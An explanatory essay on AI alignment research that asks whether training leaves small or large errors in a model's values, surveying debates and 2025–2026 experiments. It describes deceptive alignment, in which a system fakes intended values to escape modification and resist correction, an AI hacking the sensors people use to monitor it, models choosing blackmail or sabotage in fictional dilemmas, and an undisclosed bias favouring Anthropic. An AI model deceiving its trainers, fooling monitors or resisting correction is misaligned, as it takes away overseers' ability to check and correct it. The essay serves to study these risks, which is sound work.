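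Many people hope that competition among AI systems would help. Carlsmith considers the hard case, in which many agents share power but none has exactly your values. They might trade until they behaved like a single agent with a merged utility function. Or they might divide up the universe, with one making paperclips, another staples, and another thumbtacks. Perhaps rivals would stop one another from pushing their goals to the extreme, but Carlsmith can't find a convincing example, and an agent with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has. He thinks the idea deserves more work.

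Fragility could also make such a balance less stable, because it applies to an AI's values as well as human ones. If a future optimized for human values is nearly worthless to an AI with slightly different values, that AI has more to gain from taking control and might try even when its chances are poor.

Grace argued in 2019 that it matters whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. Individuals, companies and political processes already pursue goals that don't match broad human values, while law, social pressure and individual campaigns pull them back. She already finds this fairly alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would make it worse, and she thinks AI might even help. As an illustration, suppose AI makes 1% of important decisions today and its share doubles every year. If people also halve its remaining errors every year, after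 six years AI makes 64% of the decisions with a sixty-fourth of the original errors. If halving the errors takes two years instead, an eighth of them remain.

One objection is that today's misaligned actors are held in check mainly by others with similar power. No government has managed to eliminate dissent, but an AI system stronger than most other actors combined might, even if it became that strong slowly. Another commenter worried that advanced AI would be the last good chance to fix whatever was still wrong.

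Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought things were reasonably likely to go badly if a system's learned values were frozen while its abilities kept growing, but he expected the system to keep learning. Steve Byrnes suggested that people might be able to correct an AI even after its capabilities rose suddenly. An AI that understood and respected people's desire to stay in control would presumably ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could still catch its other mistakes. But the respect would have to be genuine, because an AI that only imitated it could stop asking once it no longer needed permission.

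## Whether training leaves small errors or large ones

### Grace's distance d

Small errors everywhere do little harm, but a few large ones can be ruinous, so it matters a lot which kind training leaves. Grace uses d for the distance between the values developers train a system to have and the values it ends up with. She thinks d doesn't have to be zero, so she asks whether it will be small enough.

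She expects d to be very small unless one of two things goes wrong. The first is that a finite number of training examples leaves some mismatch between the intended values and the learned ones. The second is that developers might accidentally create a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. She accepts that such a system's real values could be "just about anything".

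Limited data worries Grace less, because more data makes d smaller. If people also learn much of what they value from examples, the differences between their values come from a similar process and may be similar in size to an AI's errors. Developers could probably make an AI's learning more accurate than a person's. Grace thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI has learned faces might carry them out better than she does.

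The comparison with people is weaker if a lot of human value is inborn. Two people raised on different examples may still agree because they have similar brains, and an AI doesn't share that similarity. Another limit, raised by a commenter on Grace's 2019 essay, is that examples of human behavior don't show which behavior is a mistake. Someone who has resolved to quit smoking but lights a cigarette may value smoking, or may be failing to do what they value. More examples of the same behavior wouldn't settle which. The commenter thought developers would have to add their own assumptions, which could leave out something important.

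### Systems that only pretend

Grace's other exception is deceptive alignment, in which a trained system acts on the intended values only because doing so serves different goals of its own. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, explains how this could arise. Training repeatedly adjusts a system to score better on some objective. Suppose the system itself becomes an optimizer with its own goal. If training is varied enough, the system may come to understand the training objective fully and learn that training will modify it if it scores poorly. If it cares about what happens later, it then has a reason to score well, because doing so protects its goal from modification.

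One reply to Grace's 2019 essay argued that her picture of a "somewhat misaligned" AI fails once the system starts pretending to be aligned. While a system openly pursues its goal, a wrong goal tends to produce worse behavior, which training discourages. A pretending system behaves well whatever its goal is, so training no longer discourages a wrong goal, and the goal could be completely wrong instead of slightly wrong. The system might even find ways to interfere with later attempts to correct it. Pretense could also begin after training, if a system with a slightly wrong long-term goal discovered deception as a strategy or if a competing AI steered it that way.

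This argument removes a reason to expect the system's goals to be close to the intended ones, but it doesn't show that they will be far off. A system whose goals were nearly right when it began to pretend would want to keep them. The size of the error depends on how early the system starts pretending and how much its goals drift afterwards. Jenner and Treutlein point out that Grace gives no reason to think deceptive systems are unlikely. They expect goals that diverge from the training objective to be a big problem without specific countermeasures, but are less sure how hard those countermeasures will be to find.

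### Prediction and guarantee

Even an honest system might categorize the world differently from people. Wentworth raised this concern when he objected that nobody knows the relevant distance measure. Shah replied in 2019 that machine learning seems very good at learning distance measures. He said that simple mathematical rules for vision or speech recognition would be fragile too, yet learned systems do those tasks well.

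The obvious counterevidence is adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. Shah blamed these errors on the training data. He thought a system would understand objects roughly as people do if it learned from more varied images, along with touch and perhaps sound, and could act on the world and watch the results. He expected that such a system wouldn't misclassify a picture of the ocean because someone had put a baseball on top of it.

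Wentworth replied that a network can predict motion or hidden pixels very well without treating the same things as similar that people do. He eventually agreed that a vision model trained on richer data would probably have a human-like concept of a tree, but he didn't expect this to extend to values, which nobody knows how to define. Shah had not claimed that richer images would teach a system human values, and he didn't know what data would, partly because he wasn't sure exactly what people value.

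By this point Shah and Wentworth agreed about trees and were both unsure how to describe values, but they wanted different things from an answer. Shah was predicting what would probably happen. Wentworth wanted a way to check, though not a mathematical proof, and thought a prediction nobody could verify was useless for safety. He compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge. An assistant who has studied millions of bridges may report that a scaled-up standard design will probably stand, but an engineer would still want to simulate the new bridge before building it. Wentworth worried that extrapolating to a record-breaking system relies on a model of the world that may be wrong.

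Another commenter objected that the aim is to save the world and verification is only one means of doing so. Shah said that Grace's essay was about the empirical question, and that its answer matters for prioritizing research. If Wentworth thought unverified systems would almost certainly be disastrous, Shah wanted to hear why.

Shah is right about what Grace was asking. A well-supported prediction should change your estimate of the risk even if you can't verify it for any particular system. But it is much less useful for deciding whether to give one system irreversible power, because a system with the wrong concepts might pass all the tests that a system with the right ones would.

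Checking may also be getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more of what the model is doing. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, is developing ways to inspect the model's internal activity directly (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

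Shah also rejected the part of the setup in which AI systems guess human values and then optimize the guess. He wanted systems that try to help, as a personal assistant can help you without knowing your values. Wentworth doubted that this avoids the central problem, since developers would still need to define wanting and agency, which seemed to him much harder to capture than the concept of a tree. Still, people could correct such an assistant, so its initial guess about their values wouldn't need to be as accurate.

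### Being good and looking good

Jenner and Treutlein think Grace worries about the wrong source of error. Limited data is a potential problem, but a bigger one is that developers have no training signal for what is actually good, only human judgments, which reward what looks good to humans. In their view, even a system that perfectly predicted those judgments would be unsafe to optimize for.

In an example from a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, an AI takes over all the sensors people use to monitor a situation and makes them show that everything is fine when it isn't. People looking at the sensors approve, so a reward function learned from their approval could give this outcome a high score.

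To see why more data doesn't help, let U be the true value of an outcome, H the score that human judges would give it and U′ the score the system learns. On any outcome,

|U′ − U| ≤ |U′ − H| + |H − U|

The first term on the right is the system's error in learning human judgments, which more examples can reduce. The second is the judges' own error, which remains even with more judgments of the same kind. Suppose the judges give a score of 100 both to a good outcome worth 100 and to one worth 0 that was achieved by hacking the sensors. A system that has learned the judges' scores perfectly will overrate the hacked outcome by 100 points. If hacking the sensors is easier than fixing the problem, the system will hack them.

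Grace's comparison with other people doesn't cover this case either, because people with quite different values would presumably all object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them.

A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's reply was nevertheless more worried about having too little data. The response was that developers can at least notice that problem, because a system that hasn't learned what people approve of will do things they don't approve of. Developers can then hold the system back and keep working on it. The commenter doubted that they would do this, and thought they already deploy models without being able to tell whether those models are aligned.

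Developers could collect data with less error by giving the judges more time, better instruments or help from other AI systems, for example by having two systems debate in front of a human. In the same discussion, the reply to a question about using AI systems to keep others in check was that nobody yet knows how to make such methods work well enough. Jenner and Treutlein also grant that a system trained on human approval may not end up pursuing approval as its goal, so it might not inherit the large error that the argument identifies in the training signal.

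### Understanding values and acting on them

An AI might hack the sensors even though it knows people would hate that. Jenner and Treutlein say an AI's knowledge of what people want won't matter unless developers can get it to act on that knowledge. Yudkowsky's defenders say this was always the point of his argument, while his critics say he once expected that getting an AI to understand what people want would be a large part of the difficulty.

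One of the texts they argue over is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which Yudkowsky imagines someone wishing for their mother to be farther from the center of a building. The person wants her alive and unhurt but doesn't include that in the wish. In Matthew Barnett's description of the story, the genie throws her out of the building.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) said that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues more optimistic. He agreed that they had never doubted a superintelligence would understand human values. But he thought they had also expected it to be hard to get a function that people could query to learn how good an outcome is. He quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia*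 where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI.

Barnett argued that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and that it generally does what users mean. He didn't claim that it cares about maximizing human value.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He argued that wishes are complicated, so developers have a lot to get into an AI's preferences, and that they can't reliably get anything into its preferences even if it can predict human judgments perfectly. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand humans.

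One participant, trying to state the remaining disagreement, said that if developers can write a program that asks GPT what is good, they no longer need to put all of human value into it, only a short instruction. Someone replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is also short, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas developers could build a language model into the system's own reasoning.

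The historical record is mixed. The 2009 essay fits Yudkowsky's account, since the mind without boredom that it describes lacks a motive to avoid repetition. However, a commenter in the discussion of faces pointed to a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*, in which Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess in roughly that way. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that they hadn't expected AI to reach GPT-4's skill with language so early.

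A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky framed the issue more usefully, saying that current language models do care about people's preferences and asking whether powerful ones will care robustly. They would need to have no competing aims, generalize correctly instead of merely seeking approval, and keep working under much stronger optimization. This is close to asking how large d is and where the errors lie. When Barnett restated his view a year later, his claim was narrower than the one his critics had attributed to him. He said that people around 2015 feared AI systems that would follow flawed goals rigidly and literally, and that current language models don't behave that way.

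In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares focus on how training shapes preferences. They write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match ours, however developers train it. They compare training to evolution, which produced a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. They also discount friendly behavior in current models, because developers trained the models to behave that way and many different goals could produce the same behavior.

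In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison between evolution and training. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like human learning. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also argue that the misbehavior the book cites, such as blackmail and antisemitism, looks human rather than alien. They want specific evidence for hidden goals, just as you would want it before believing that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

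They are right that training acts more directly than evolution. But their example assumes that the child's teachers sincerely condemn lending and can recognize it. It doesn't cover the case of the hacked sensors, where the teachers approve of the wrong thing. A taste for blackmail would also be dangerous in a powerful system, even though it is a human trait.

### Experiments on how trained values generalize

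Recent experiments test part of this directly by training a model in one kind of situation and observing it in another. Researchers count how often the model misbehaves in situations they have thought of. This doesn't measure d, because a model that behaves well 99% of the time might have nearly correct values or badly wrong ones that rarely affect what it does. Nor does it measure the value of a future, because none of these models had the power to reshape the world around its preferences, and nobody has a way to score the result if one did.

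Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured how often it took the unethical option. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
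|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice result is the best evidence here for Grace's side. In the training examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only advises, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. The model also did better on a broader automated audit. Both results are roughly what you would expect if the model had learned something about why blackmail is wrong, rather than a rule for one kind of test.

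The other rows are less comforting. Every training example in the second row showed the right behavior, yet the model still misbehaved 15% of the time. Training on situations like the test could bring the test score close to zero without improving results on the separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have been misled. The advice training also depended on its final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its intended values. When Kutasov and colleagues left that step out, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

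A different kind of training used documents about that statement, which Anthropic calls a constitution, along with stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this training cut the model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The model still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. So, at least in what it reported, the model had not adopted everything it had learned about the intended values.

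Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the problems, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This also favors Grace, but only for failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues chose such failures because flawed human judgment could let errors pass unnoticed on other tasks. Jenner and Treutlein have the same worry.

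Lindsey is less encouraging, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This favors Grace's critics, but it is a general assessment by people who work on the models, not a measured rate.

Training on a narrow task can also cause errors far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

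This counts against the idea that slightly bad data produces slightly bad values. But the model seems to have generalized along a distinction people would recognize, between helping a user and secretly harming one, which fits Shah's prediction of human-like concepts. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Evans, describes a possible opposite effect, "emergent alignment", in which narrow training on good behavior makes a model behave better in general.

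The same summary reports a subtler fault in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave. Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it didn't disclose the bias. Such an error might be small in every conversation, or it might reflect a loyalty that would matter much more in a system with power. The test results are consistent with either.

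Carlsmith thinks odd concepts may still be good enough. Image classifiers misclassify adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person, but they can be reliable enough for their purpose. He finds it plausible that if a messy mix of strange drives makes today's models behave safely in new situations, such a mix could do the same in more powerful ones.

Evan Hubinger (2025), who helped develop the idea of deceptive alignment, is fairly positive about current models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He would find it "a pretty close call" to choose between the values Claude 3 Opus would hold on reflection and those a median human would, and he would probably pick Claude's. That puts at least one model near the region Grace described. Yet Hubinger remains very worried about future systems, partly because he expects that once models are smarter than their overseers, it will be much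 harder for people to review directly what they do, as they still can with today's models.
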